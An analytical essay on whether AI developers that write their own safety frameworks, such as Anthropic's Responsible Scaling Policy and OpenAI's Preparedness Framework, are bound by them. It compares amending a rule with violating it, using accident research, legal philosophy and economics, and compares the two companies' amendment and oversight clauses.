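# Revising Self-Authored AI Safety Frameworks Instead of Violating Them

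## Safety frameworks and what counts as violating one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover catastrophic risks such as AI help with biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of human control over autonomous systems. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary, although a few governments now require large developers to publish one.

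A developer that finds one of its own safety rules inconvenient may not have to break it, because it can first change the text and then act within the new wording. Sometimes revision is responsible, since a framework deals with abilities that no model had when it was written, and some of the developer's guesses about them will be wrong. But a rule constrains a developer little if the developer can drop it at will. Singhal (2026) makes a related objection to the whole arrangement in *The Conscience Fallacy*, which is that the company under scrutiny also decides how much risk is tolerable.

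### The if-then structure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, hold that a complete framework should cover how the developer identifies risks, how it measures them and how much risk it will accept, what it will do to reduce them, and who in the company decides and who checks. At the core are conditional promises, or if-then commitments. Each has four elements:

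- a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards;
- an evaluation, meaning the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold;
- the safeguard that the developer must then have in place;
- a consequence if the safeguard is missing, for instance that the developer holds the model back or stops training it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how the "if", the "then" and the consequence fit together. The versions in force before February 2026 sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example of the "if". If a model gained biological abilities that could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company was to adopt the stricter safeguards. The "then" covered theft of the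 model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and misuse by its users. On misuse, ASL-3 dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs and block content of concern. As for the consequence, the company hoped the policy would compel it to treat such safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

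The hardest part was evaluating the models. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In cases like this, the company applied the safeguards as a precaution. A developer with other priorities could have concluded from the same results that no model had crossed the threshold.

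### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when large language models were essentially chat interfaces. It hoped that other companies would follow and that such policies would become industry standards or inform legislation. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to publishing such frameworks. By 2025 twelve had done so, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count twelve, but they include companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

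The twelve documents vary a good deal in how much they commit companies to do. Stelling and colleagues scored each against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers point out that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and the scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The wording of the commitments matters more here than the scores. Most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development. A promise only to consider a pause is hard to break, and such wording makes it hard for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

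### Errors, violations and the need for a rule

Much of the history of the word "violation" in the study of industrial accidents goes back to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason recalls that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 first drew him to the subject. In the half hour before the explosions, the operators broke one major plant procedure after another to finish a series of electrical tests. *Bending the rules* (2016), a paper on industrial safety, counts seven human actions that led directly to the accident and classes five as deliberate deviations from written rules and instructions.

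Reason describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent deviations from safety procedures, rules and regulations". The person means to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows. Errors are unintended, and *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* lists them as slips, lapses and mistakes. Roughly, a slip is doing something other than what one intended, a lapse is forgetting to do it, and a mistake is carrying out a bad plan as intended. The same study links errors more closely to limits in how people process information, and violations to attitudes and social factors. This difference matters in practice because the two may need different remedies, as Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) suggested in *Errors and violations on the roads*.

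If an evaluation team misreads a test result, and the company releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, the company has made an error. Better tests and a second reviewer would help prevent this. If the executives know that the safeguard is required and missing, and release the model anyway, they have committed a violation, which better tests would not prevent.

Under Reason's definition, an act can be a violation only if there is a rule to deviate from. He divides rule-related behaviour into twelve varieties, according to whether the situation had a good rule, a bad rule or no rule. Violations appear under both good and bad rules, but where there was no rule, Reason lists only "improvisation", which may be correct or mistaken. So if someone deletes a rule, an act that would have violated it becomes an improvisation, with the same hazards as before.

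The difference between revising a rule and violating it hardly matters in most workplaces, because the people who break the rules don't write them. British Rail amended its rule book every six months, but a shunter in a freight yard could not amend it when a rule got in the way. Reason adds that amendments to safety procedures usually forbid some action that played a part in an earlier accident, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as a technology matures. An AI developer writes the rules it is supposed to follow, so it can change a rule that gets in its way, and it can loosen rules as well as tighten them.

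Accident research does have a category for bad decisions by senior management. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations that have an immediate bad effect, generally committed by front-line staff such as pilots and control room crews. Latent failures are decisions, made mostly by designers, managers, regulators and senior executives, whose damage can lie dormant for a long time until a local event triggers it. A management decision that wrongly loosens a safety requirement would fit the description of a latent failure even if nobody broke a rule.

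Reason also gave grounds for expecting such decisions to put production ahead of safety. Resources a company puts into production bring fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, while resources put into safety bring uncertain results and feedback that is intermittent and often deceptive until an accident happens. He was writing about power stations, ferries and chemical plants, but his argument doesn't depend on the technology. It is a reason to look closely at amendments that developers make under commercial pressure, though it cannot show that any particular amendment was wrong.

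### Bad rules, missing rules and rules nobody enforces

Breaking a rule is not always wrong. Reason's plainest example is British Rail's shunters, who were forbidden to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. Some wagons had couplings too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons first touched. The only immediate way to join them was to stand between them as they met. Men died doing this every year, so the rule addressed a real danger, but it was unworkable for those wagons.

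During the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in July 1988, emergency procedures required the crew to gather in the galley area near the top of the platform. This area lay in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour after the first explosion, and most of those who complied died. A group of divers ignored the procedures, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Reason classes the divers' action as a "correct violation".

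Bad procedures are common, too. In his 1990 paper, Reason reports an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants. Among the root causes that involved human performance, deficient procedures or documentation made up 43 per cent and failure to follow procedures 16 per cent. The later chapter puts the share due to bad procedures in the nuclear industry at nearly 70 per cent, but it counts procedures that staff did not know about or could not find. These figures support developers' claim that they must be free to revise their frameworks. If mature industries with decades of accident reports still write so many defective rules, AI developers will have written some as well. The sensible response is to correct a defective rule before somebody has to choose between obeying it and doing the right thing.

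Other situations have no rule at all. Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, interviewed 24 staff at community pharmacies in England and Wales. One pharmacist gave the example of a delivery driver calling in sick when patients still need their medicines. Safety frameworks have such gaps by design. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. A developer whose model reached a level with no defined safeguards would have no specific requirement to violate, even if the model were dangerous.

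That result seems too lenient, and some safety researchers define the term more widely. According to *Bending the rules*, deviations from good practice may count as violations even when nobody has formally laid the practice down. On this view, deleting a requirement would not clear a developer of a violation if the rest of the field still regarded the safeguard as good practice. But good practice is hard to establish. Pharmacies have professional standards that long predate any one shop's procedures, whereas in frontier AI the frameworks themselves are much of the evidence of what good practice is. A developer that weakens its own framework therefore also weakens the standard against which others might judge it. For this reason, "violation" is used below in the narrower sense of a deliberate departure from a rule in force at the time of the act.

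Some rules exist on paper but nobody enforces them. Reason uses the term "routine" violations for corner-cutting that becomes habit where management seldom punishes breaches or rewards compliance. He compares them to the tracks people wear across the grass in a park when the paved paths take a longer route. Jones and colleagues put 14 of the 31 violations that pharmacy staff described in this group, more than in any other. In another of their cases, an area manager told a pharmacist not to report a mistake with a controlled drug. The patient had not been harmed, the paperwork was considerable, and the company had let such things pass before. The manager set the reporting rule aside without changing it in the written procedures.

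Evidence on individual workers gives little support for stricter policing. In a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that Reason describes, supervision and punishment accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. Four other factors accounted for 64 per cent: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw a better way of working, how highly they rated their own skill, and how well the work had been planned. Adding supervision and punishment to these raised the figure only to 67 per cent. A company may respond more strongly to penalties than a platform worker does, but the study suggests that an unworkable rule will be broken even under close supervision.

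### A model past the threshold and a safeguard that is not ready

Suppose a framework requires safeguard S once a model reaches capability threshold T, where T is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon and S is a classifier that reliably blocks such help. The developer trains a new model, and evaluations show that it has crossed T, but the engineers need three more months to finish S. The developer has five options.

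| Option | What the developer does | Does the text change? | Does the model go out without S? | Does the developer break a rule in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Holds the model back until S works | No | No | No |
| Violate | Releases the model and leaves the rule as it stands | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinterpret | Decides that the rule, properly read, does not require S yet | No | Yes | Open to dispute |
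| Grant an exemption | Keeps the rule but excuses this model from it | No | Yes | Not if the framework allows exemptions |
| Amend | Removes, weakens or postpones the requirement, then releases the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The framework was meant to make the company wait. For those three months, the company earns nothing from the model, and a rival may release a comparable one.

A developer can reinterpret its framework only when the text or the evidence is ambiguous, and often both are. The company might decide that its tests do not settle whether the model has crossed T, or that a half-finished classifier already counts as S. The biology results that Anthropic found ambiguous would easily allow the claim about T. Vague terms make reinterpretation easier still. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often define the risk they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable"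 and no measurable condition. A reinterpretation can be honest, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from one made for convenience.

A developer that grants an exemption is more candid, because it concedes that the rule applies and then excuses one model from it. Whether the exemption violates the framework depends largely on whether the framework provides for exemptions and who may grant them. Without such a provision, the executive who waives S is in much the same position as the area manager who told the pharmacist not to file the report.

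A developer that amends its framework before a release leaves the cleanest record. Suppose one developer follows its amendment procedure to delete the requirement for S on Monday, then releases its model on Tuesday. A second developer, with an identical model and framework, keeps the requirement but releases on Tuesday without meeting it. Both models pose the same danger to the public. Only the second developer has committed a violation on the narrow definition, yet its rule still applies to its next model, while the first developer has removed the rule for all its future models. However, if the requirement was a bad rule, like the one British Rail's shunters could not follow, the first developer has fixed a problem that the second still has. The open question is whether amending a rule and then releasing the model differs in substance from releasing it in breach of the rule.

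## Whether a developer can bind itself with a rule it is free to change

In 1651, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that no one can bind himself with a rule he is free to change. Chapter 26 of his *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions online text) considers the sovereign of a state, the person or assembly that makes and repeals its laws. A sovereign can repeal a law he finds troublesome, and Hobbes infers that the law never bound him, because someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. More generally, Hobbes reasons that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

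If Hobbes is right, a framework doesn't bind the developer that wrote it and only states what the company currently intends. Amending a rule the day before releasing a model would then be no different in substance from releasing the model in breach of that rule.

A framework can bind an engineer or a product manager who has no power to amend it, even if it cannot bind the company as a whole. Jean-Jacques Rousseau similarly accepted the maxim that nobody is bound by commitments to himself but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, thought a citizen could still owe duties to the sovereign people, because each citizen is only a part of it. How much the framework constrains a release depends on who can amend it, and it does little if the executive who wants the release can also approve the amendment.

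### Who could hold the developer to its promise

Hobbes's conclusion applies to someone bound only to himself, so a developer might still be bound to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of owing a friend $5 for a coffee. You cannot opt out of the debt, but your friend can cancel it by saying "My treat". If you owe the $5 to yourself, you can cancel it yourself, and the debt no longer seems to bind you. In the late 1950s the philosopher Marcus Singer argued from this puzzle that there are no duties to oneself. If one person owes another a duty, he reasoned, the second person holds a right, and anyone who holds a right can give it up, which ends the duty. But nobody can release himself from an obligation. Singer concluded that people who "promise themselves" something are only expressing a firm resolve to do it.

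A framework that a developer owes to nobody else is a resolution in Singer's sense. To be a promise, it needs a promisee, someone other than the developer who can grant or refuse a release, and being protected by the rule doesn't make someone a promisee. Muñoz's 2020 philosophy paper *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* gives the example of a promise to water your petunias. If I let them die, I wrong you, not the plants, because I owed the watering to you. Safeguards exist for the public's benefit, but the public, like the petunias, may have no standing to insist on them.

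Investors and paying users are easy to identify, but many of them would gain from an early release. Suppose, in Muñoz's example, you promise someone a ride home from the airport, and you know they would happily let you off and find another way. He argues that you still owe the ride, but the promise by itself gives you no reason to drive there, since you could just as well phone and ask to be let off. Similarly, a promise hardly constrains a developer if it is made to investors or users who would readily let the developer out of it.

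Employees are better candidates. Some may have joined a company because of its framework, and they can object or resign if it drops a rule, but they can't veto the change. Governments heard leading developers commit at the Seoul summit to publishing frameworks, but a developer that loosens one rule can reply that it still publishes one. The public bears much of the risk, so it may have the strongest claim, but it can decide whether to release a company from its commitment only through governments.

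In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that lawmakers can bind themselves by a statute much as a person does by a promise, but that usually nobody is in the special position of the promisee. He thought lawmakers were more like a person who declares himself trustee of property for others. That seems a better model for a framework too, since a trustee takes on duties to people who never bargained for them. But someone who sets up a trust can reserve a power to revoke it, and developers generally reserve the power to amend their frameworks.

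A developer that publishes a rule and says it may revise the rule has promised, at most, to follow the rule until then and to revise it only in the way it has described. Revising the rule in that way doesn't break the promise, even if the promise was made to the public. People who expected the rule to last may feel cheated, and whether they have good reason to depends on how clearly the developer told them it might change.

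### Bound until the rule changes

Several philosophers think Hobbes was wrong even about someone bound only to himself. G. A. Cohen replied that the sovereign has the authority to make laws and those laws cover his own actions, so they bind him until he repeals them, even if he could do so at any time. Connie Rosati makes the same point about promises. Everyone accepts that a promisor is under an obligation even though the promisee could release her at any moment, and Rosati sees no reason to treat a promise to oneself differently. Muñoz, who defends both of them, compares this kind of obligation to a door that stays locked until someone tries to go through it, and then unlocks automatically.

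He also tests Hobbes's claim in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Write ◊p for "p is permissible". Hobbes's claim then becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

or, in words, whatever one may permissibly make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a state that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. I may petition, and if I petition successfully I may bake. It doesn't follow that I may bake without petitioning. A framework works the same way. The developer may amend the requirement for a safeguard, and once it has done so it may release the model without one, but a release without the amendment is still forbidden.

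Amending and violating are different acts, but Muñoz concedes that the difference may matter very little to the person who holds the power. If the law forbids littering and the sovereign can change the law at will, the law gives him no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter without changing the law first. The underlying principle is that a consideration cannot be a reason against doing something if its force disappears as soon as one decides to do it. Similarly, a rule that a developer can drop at will gives it no reason to build the required safeguard, only a reason to amend the rule before releasing without it. Another philosopher, Paul Schofield, sees no point in calling such requirements duties.

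Muñoz's argument depends on how easily one can release oneself from a duty. In his account of duties to oneself, choosing to act against the duty automatically waives it. A company's framework is harder to escape, because deciding to ship a model doesn't change a published document. Someone has to draft the change, get it approved and publish it, and other people can read it and ask for an explanation. The philosopher P. S. Atiyah doubted that a secret vow creates any obligation, partly because one can break it without risk of legal, moral or social censure. A company with a published framework does face some of that risk.

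Other philosophers hold that a release can fail even when the person means to grant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kanygina's example of Linda, a diabetic who craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. Kanygina argues that such a weak-willed or negligent decision does not validly release Linda from her duty to look after her health. Consent between two people must similarly be informed, voluntary and competent. By analogy, executives who rush through an amendment without looking at the evidence on the risk may have changed the text without validly releasing the developer from its commitment. Thomas Hill, however, sees nothing wrong with dropping a promise to oneself in light of new information that one could not have anticipated. Janis Schaab's example is someone who promises herself to save up for a laptop and then gets a raise. A developer that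 learns its tests measure the wrong thing is in much the same position.

Some duties don't come from a framework. Muñoz suggests that a few duties may be too important for anyone to waive for trivial reasons, such as the duty not to kill someone, even with their consent. He admits he has no theory of why. But if a company has a duty not to expose strangers to a serious risk of mass death, it had that duty before it wrote a framework, and amending the framework would not remove it.

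### Rules about changing rules

Hart thought that introducing powers to change rules was as important as the invention of the wheel, so he would not have regarded the power to amend as a defect. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a later chapter of the same book, he imagines a society that has only primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. Nobody in it can deliberately repeal a rule that has become harmful, or add one to deal with a new danger. The rules change only slowly, as people come to treat an optional practice as a duty or stop objecting to breaches of an old rule. Individuals also cannot release one another from obligations. Hart's remedy is a rule of change, which gives someone the power to introduce and remove primary rules and may set a procedure for doing so.

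Breaking a primary rule and failing to follow a rule of change have different consequences. Hart explains that a person who makes a will without the required two witnesses has not committed an offence, but the will has no legal effect. The same reasoning applies to a badly made amendment. Suppose a framework requires the board to approve any change, and the chief executive drops a required safeguard without asking the board. The announcement has no effect, so the safeguard is still required. If the company then releases the model without it, the company has violated the framework, however sincerely its executives believe that they amended it. A demanding procedure therefore makes it possible for an attempted amendment to fail, as well as slowing the developer down.

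Someone still has to decide whether the amendment failed. Hart's legal systems also have rules of adjudication, which empower particular people to decide whether someone has broken a primary rule. He thought lacking such officials was a much more serious defect than lacking official punishment, because disputes over violations can otherwise go on indefinitely. A developer that also judges its own compliance is writing, changing and adjudicating the same rule.

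The American legal theorist Lon Fuller studied a related problem, how a ruler can issue rules and still fail to make law. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of a king called Rex who fails in eight ways, all listed in a blog post, *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008). Two of them bear directly on safety frameworks. The first is changing the rules so often that people cannot use them to guide their actions, and the second is administering the rules differently from how they were announced. Fuller discusses them separately, under the headings of constancy through time and congruence between official action and declared rule.

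A developer that openly violates its own rule fails on congruence, because its conduct doesn't match its text. It can avoid this by rewriting the rule whenever the rule would constrain it, but then it fails on constancy, because nobody can plan around the text. Engineers don't know which safeguard to build, and a government deciding whether to legislate doesn't know what the company will do next year. Fuller's list also gives some support to revising, because another of Rex's failures is to require people to do things they cannot do. If a framework demands a test that nobody knows how to run, keeping that requirement for the sake of constancy would also be a failure.

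Fuller's test can show that a set of rules is too unstable to guide anyone, but it doesn't explain why a ruler would keep a rule that has become a nuisance. Hart's partial explanation is that people speak of a rule as imposing an obligation when the general demand for conformity is insistent and those who deviate face great social pressure, which may consist only of criticism or shame. How far a framework binds its developer depends largely on whether the people who would criticise a violation would criticise an amendment as strongly.

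### Why a well-meaning developer would still want to change its rule

A developer whose executives have good judgement may still need binding rules. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives an economic argument for this. It shows that even a policymaker who shares society's goals and knows exactly what each policy will do can get a worse outcome by choosing the best action at every moment than by following a fixed rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize describes it as the article's key insight.

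One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is for nobody to build houses there, but if people do build, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. The government may announce that it will never pay for flood protection, but people can predict that it will pay once the houses are standing, so they build anyway and the government pays. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. Patents are similar. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone can copy it freely, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected the government to allow that.

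The mathematics isolates what goes wrong. Let there be two periods, with policies π₁ and π₂. Other people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period. S is the social goal. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ sets

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0$$

where X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people respond to policy. The best plan, seen from the start, has an extra term:

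$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

People anticipate the later policy, so it affects their earlier decisions. The extra term is that effect multiplied by how much those decisions matter. By the second period the earlier decisions, x₁, have been made, so the policymaker leaves the term out. Kydland and Prescott stress that this isn't myopia, because the policymaker considers the whole future and ignores only the policy's influence on decisions already made.

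For an AI developer, x₁ would include what other people do after it publishes its framework. A government might postpone legislation, a rival might match the safeguards, and a researcher might join the developer. By then, the developer has already benefited from its promise, and loosening the rule may look best for everyone from that point on. If the others foresee this, they will not rely on the promise, and the developer will not get the benefit.

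The same problem as in the flood plain example arises inside the company. Managers who expect the leadership to amend the framework have little reason to fund a safeguard early. The safeguard is then unfinished when the model is ready, and amending the framework may really be the least bad choice. If the managers had believed the rule would hold, they might have finished the safeguard in time, and the company would have lost nothing by following the rule.

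This doesn't mean a developer should adopt rules it can never change. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside as not the central issue, and noted that a policy can handle it by depending on events everyone can observe. Developers do something similar with a competitor clause, which adjusts a requirement to what rivals do. But this works only for events the developer anticipated.

### Putting a price on the exit

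The political economist Susanne Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) starts from a puzzle very close to Hobbes's. Politicians can create and abolish independent central banks by decree, yet these banks constrain them. Some scholars had in effect assumed that politicians can never override such an institution, and others that they can do so without consequence. Lohmann finds both views silly, since politicians meddle with some institutions some of the time and sometimes make great sacrifices to keep others.

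Her explanation is what she calls an audience cost, the punishment that observers impose on a policymaker who breaks a commitment. Voters can remove a government, investors can move their capital, and other governments can stop cooperating. She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. The two at dinner can later disagree about whether anyone promised anything, but the married couple can't. A framework that sets a definite threshold and names the safeguard is closer to the wedding, while a promise to "consider" a pause is closer to the dinner.

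In 1992, Lohmann modelled a commitment that a policymaker can break by accepting a fixed loss. The policymaker hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does, but can still override or dismiss the banker. In ordinary times, the loss from overriding would exceed the gain, so the banker can follow their own preferred policy. After an extreme shock, the banker adjusts policy just enough that the policymaker would gain nothing by overriding, and so never does so.

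Counting how often a developer has amended its framework can miss ways the framework has weakened, because the option to amend a rule can affect decisions even when nobody uses it. Suppose a head of safety knows that the chief executive could get a rule changed without much difficulty. To avoid losing the rule altogether, she may read an ambiguous test result leniently and approve the model's release. The model then goes out with weaker protection, although nobody has violated or amended the framework.

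### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's framework requires a safeguard and that openly violating the rule would cost the developer $100 million through lost reputation, departing staff and legal trouble. Amending the rule first would cost $20 million, because critics object less to a revision than to a broken promise. Complying also has a cost, mainly the revenue lost while the model's release is delayed, and this varies by model. The developer chooses the cheapest option.

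| Cost of complying | If amending costs 20 | If amending costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Complies | Complies |
| 50 | Amends | Complies |
| 150 | Amends | Amends |

With an amendment cost of 20, the developer complies when compliance costs 10 and amends the rule when compliance costs 50 or 150. It never openly violates the rule, because a violation costs 100 and an amendment only 20. If the amendment cost rises to 80, the developer also complies when compliance costs 50, and amends only when compliance costs 150.

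A company can avoid violating its framework by amending it or by complying with it. From a record with no violations, an outsider can infer only that the company found amending less damaging than violating, or complying less damaging than either. That gives little idea of how much the company would sacrifice for the rule. Knowing what the company gave up when it complied would be more informative. A firm that complied at a loss of 50 has given stronger evidence of its commitment than a firm that has faced only easy cases.

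So Hobbes was wrong, at least about developers for whom amending is costly, because a revisable rule binds them until keeping it costs more than amending it. In practice, that limit may be lower than the calculation suggests, since an amendment removes the rule for later models too. If the developer expects the rule to cost it 50 on each of the next two models, keeping it will cost 100, and the developer will prefer to amend it once for 80. Secrecy also changes the result. If outsiders have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering a violation, its expected cost falls from 100 to 10, and the developer would do better to break the rule quietly than to amend it, even if amending cost only 20.

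Raising the amendment cost without limit does not help either. If amending costs 120 and violating costs 100, a developer that faces a compliance cost of 150 would violate the rule. Once amending costs more than violating, raising the amendment cost further produces violations instead of compliance, unless the cost of violating rises as well.

A high amendment cost also keeps bad rules in place. Take the middle case, where complying costs 50, and consider two versions of it. In one, the safeguard would block real help with a biological weapon. In the other, new tests have shown that it blocks nothing. An amendment cost of 20 lets the developer drop the safeguard in both versions, and a cost of 80 makes it keep the safeguard in both. Ideally, the cost would depend on whether the safeguard works. If it were 10 for dropping a useless safeguard and 80 for dropping a useful one, the developer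 would drop only the useless one.

Lohmann thinks some institutions come close to this. Every year from 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the growth of the money supply, and it regularly missed. Each time it explained the miss to a small audience of specialists, who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. She also recommends building in what German engineers call a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. In a framework, this might be a single requirement that the developer can suspend in defined circumstances without rewriting the others.

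It is hard to find an audience that can both tell a justified revision from an opportunistic one and punish the developer for the latter. Lohmann argues that a mass electorate can punish severely but cannot follow complicated excuses. If France had broken its exchange-rate peg to the German mark after German reunification, it might have had good economic reasons, but few voters would have listened to the full explanation. Specialists can follow the reasons, but there may be too few of them to do much damage. The researchers who compare versions of a safety framework line by line are specialists, and a developer can probably disappoint them without losing many customers.

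## Who may amend or reinterpret a framework

How difficult it is for a developer to amend its framework depends partly on how many people must agree and whether anyone outside the company hears of the change in time to object. Under Anthropic's written rules, the board of directors must approve a change before it takes effect. Under OpenAI's, the chief executive can make a change, and the board may reverse it.

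### Anthropic's amendment clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under this version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

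Because Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, it could publish a looser rule in the morning and release a model under it that afternoon. A company that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its rules at once, which is a reason not to impose a waiting period on every change, but that reason doesn't apply to loosening them.

Anthropic has revised its framework often, even with the Board approving changes. It adopted version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had issued four more versions by 8 July. Some of those changes added obligations, so the pace alone doesn't show that the Board readily agrees to weaken existing ones.

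The public record of changes is fairly good. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online, and for versions 3.1 to 3.3 it posted redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every change to the text since the previous version. It listed none for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. The changelog entry for that version is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate explanation.

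### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot stop

The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of the company's directors. Under the amendment clause, Anthropic must consult the Trust about a change, but the Board can approve it even if the Trust objects. Anthropic used different wording where it wanted the Trust to have a veto. To choose outside reviewers, for example, the company must consult the Board and "obtain the approval" of the Trust.

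The Trust gained that power to approve reviewers in version 3.2, of April 2026. The same version lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards.

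The Trust can also block some decisions to go ahead with a model. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Trust. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

The Board can amend the text that grants all these powers. After hearing the Trust's objections, it could abolish the Trust's right to approve reviewers, or its veto in marginal-risk cases. The Trust's strongest protection is probably its power over appointments, since it can choose directors who would take its objections seriously. Appointments work slowly, though, and an amendment can take effect the day it is published.

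### OpenAI's amendment clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a designee, then decides. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the Board may reverse it if necessary.

The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents the group from blocking an urgent decision by delay, but it also lets a chief executive amend the framework without the group's agreement.

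| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule |
| Who advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Board | Chief executive or a delegate |
| What the Board must do to stop a change | Withhold its approval | Reverse the decision |
| Notice to the public | On or before the effective date | No rule |
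| Record of changes | Changelog required | Changelog in the 2025 version, but no rule requires one |

The difference in the Board's role matters most when directors are divided or inattentive. Anthropic's framework doesn't change until its Board acts, so a deadlock there leaves the old rule in place, whereas a deadlock at OpenAI leaves the amendment in place. OpenAI also has a separate compliance framework for meeting legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own update and approval process.

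### Changing what a rule means

A developer can often get the result it wants by interpreting the existing text rather than amending it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The amendment clause doesn't cover these decisions, so they don't require Board approval, consultation with the Trust or a changelog entry. The same officer also proposes amendments, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives staff reports of possible noncompliance.

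Somebody has to interpret the policy, and a board cannot meet over every ambiguous test result. Anthropic has also publicly settled some questions of meaning that it might have left to the officer. In version 3.0, its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research was roughly whether AI had doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce advances twice as fast. Version 3.1 specified that the test refers to the growth of capabilities.

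A second question was whether AI tools would meet the threshold if progress from other sources slowed to half its old pace and the tools doubled it again. AI would have had a dramatic effect, but the overall pace would be the same as before. Under version 3.4, this case doesn't cross the threshold, because Anthropic meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. Outsiders can disagree with that choice because Anthropic wrote it into the policy. If the officer had reached the same conclusion in a memo, the threshold would have had the same practical effect, but nobody outside would have known.

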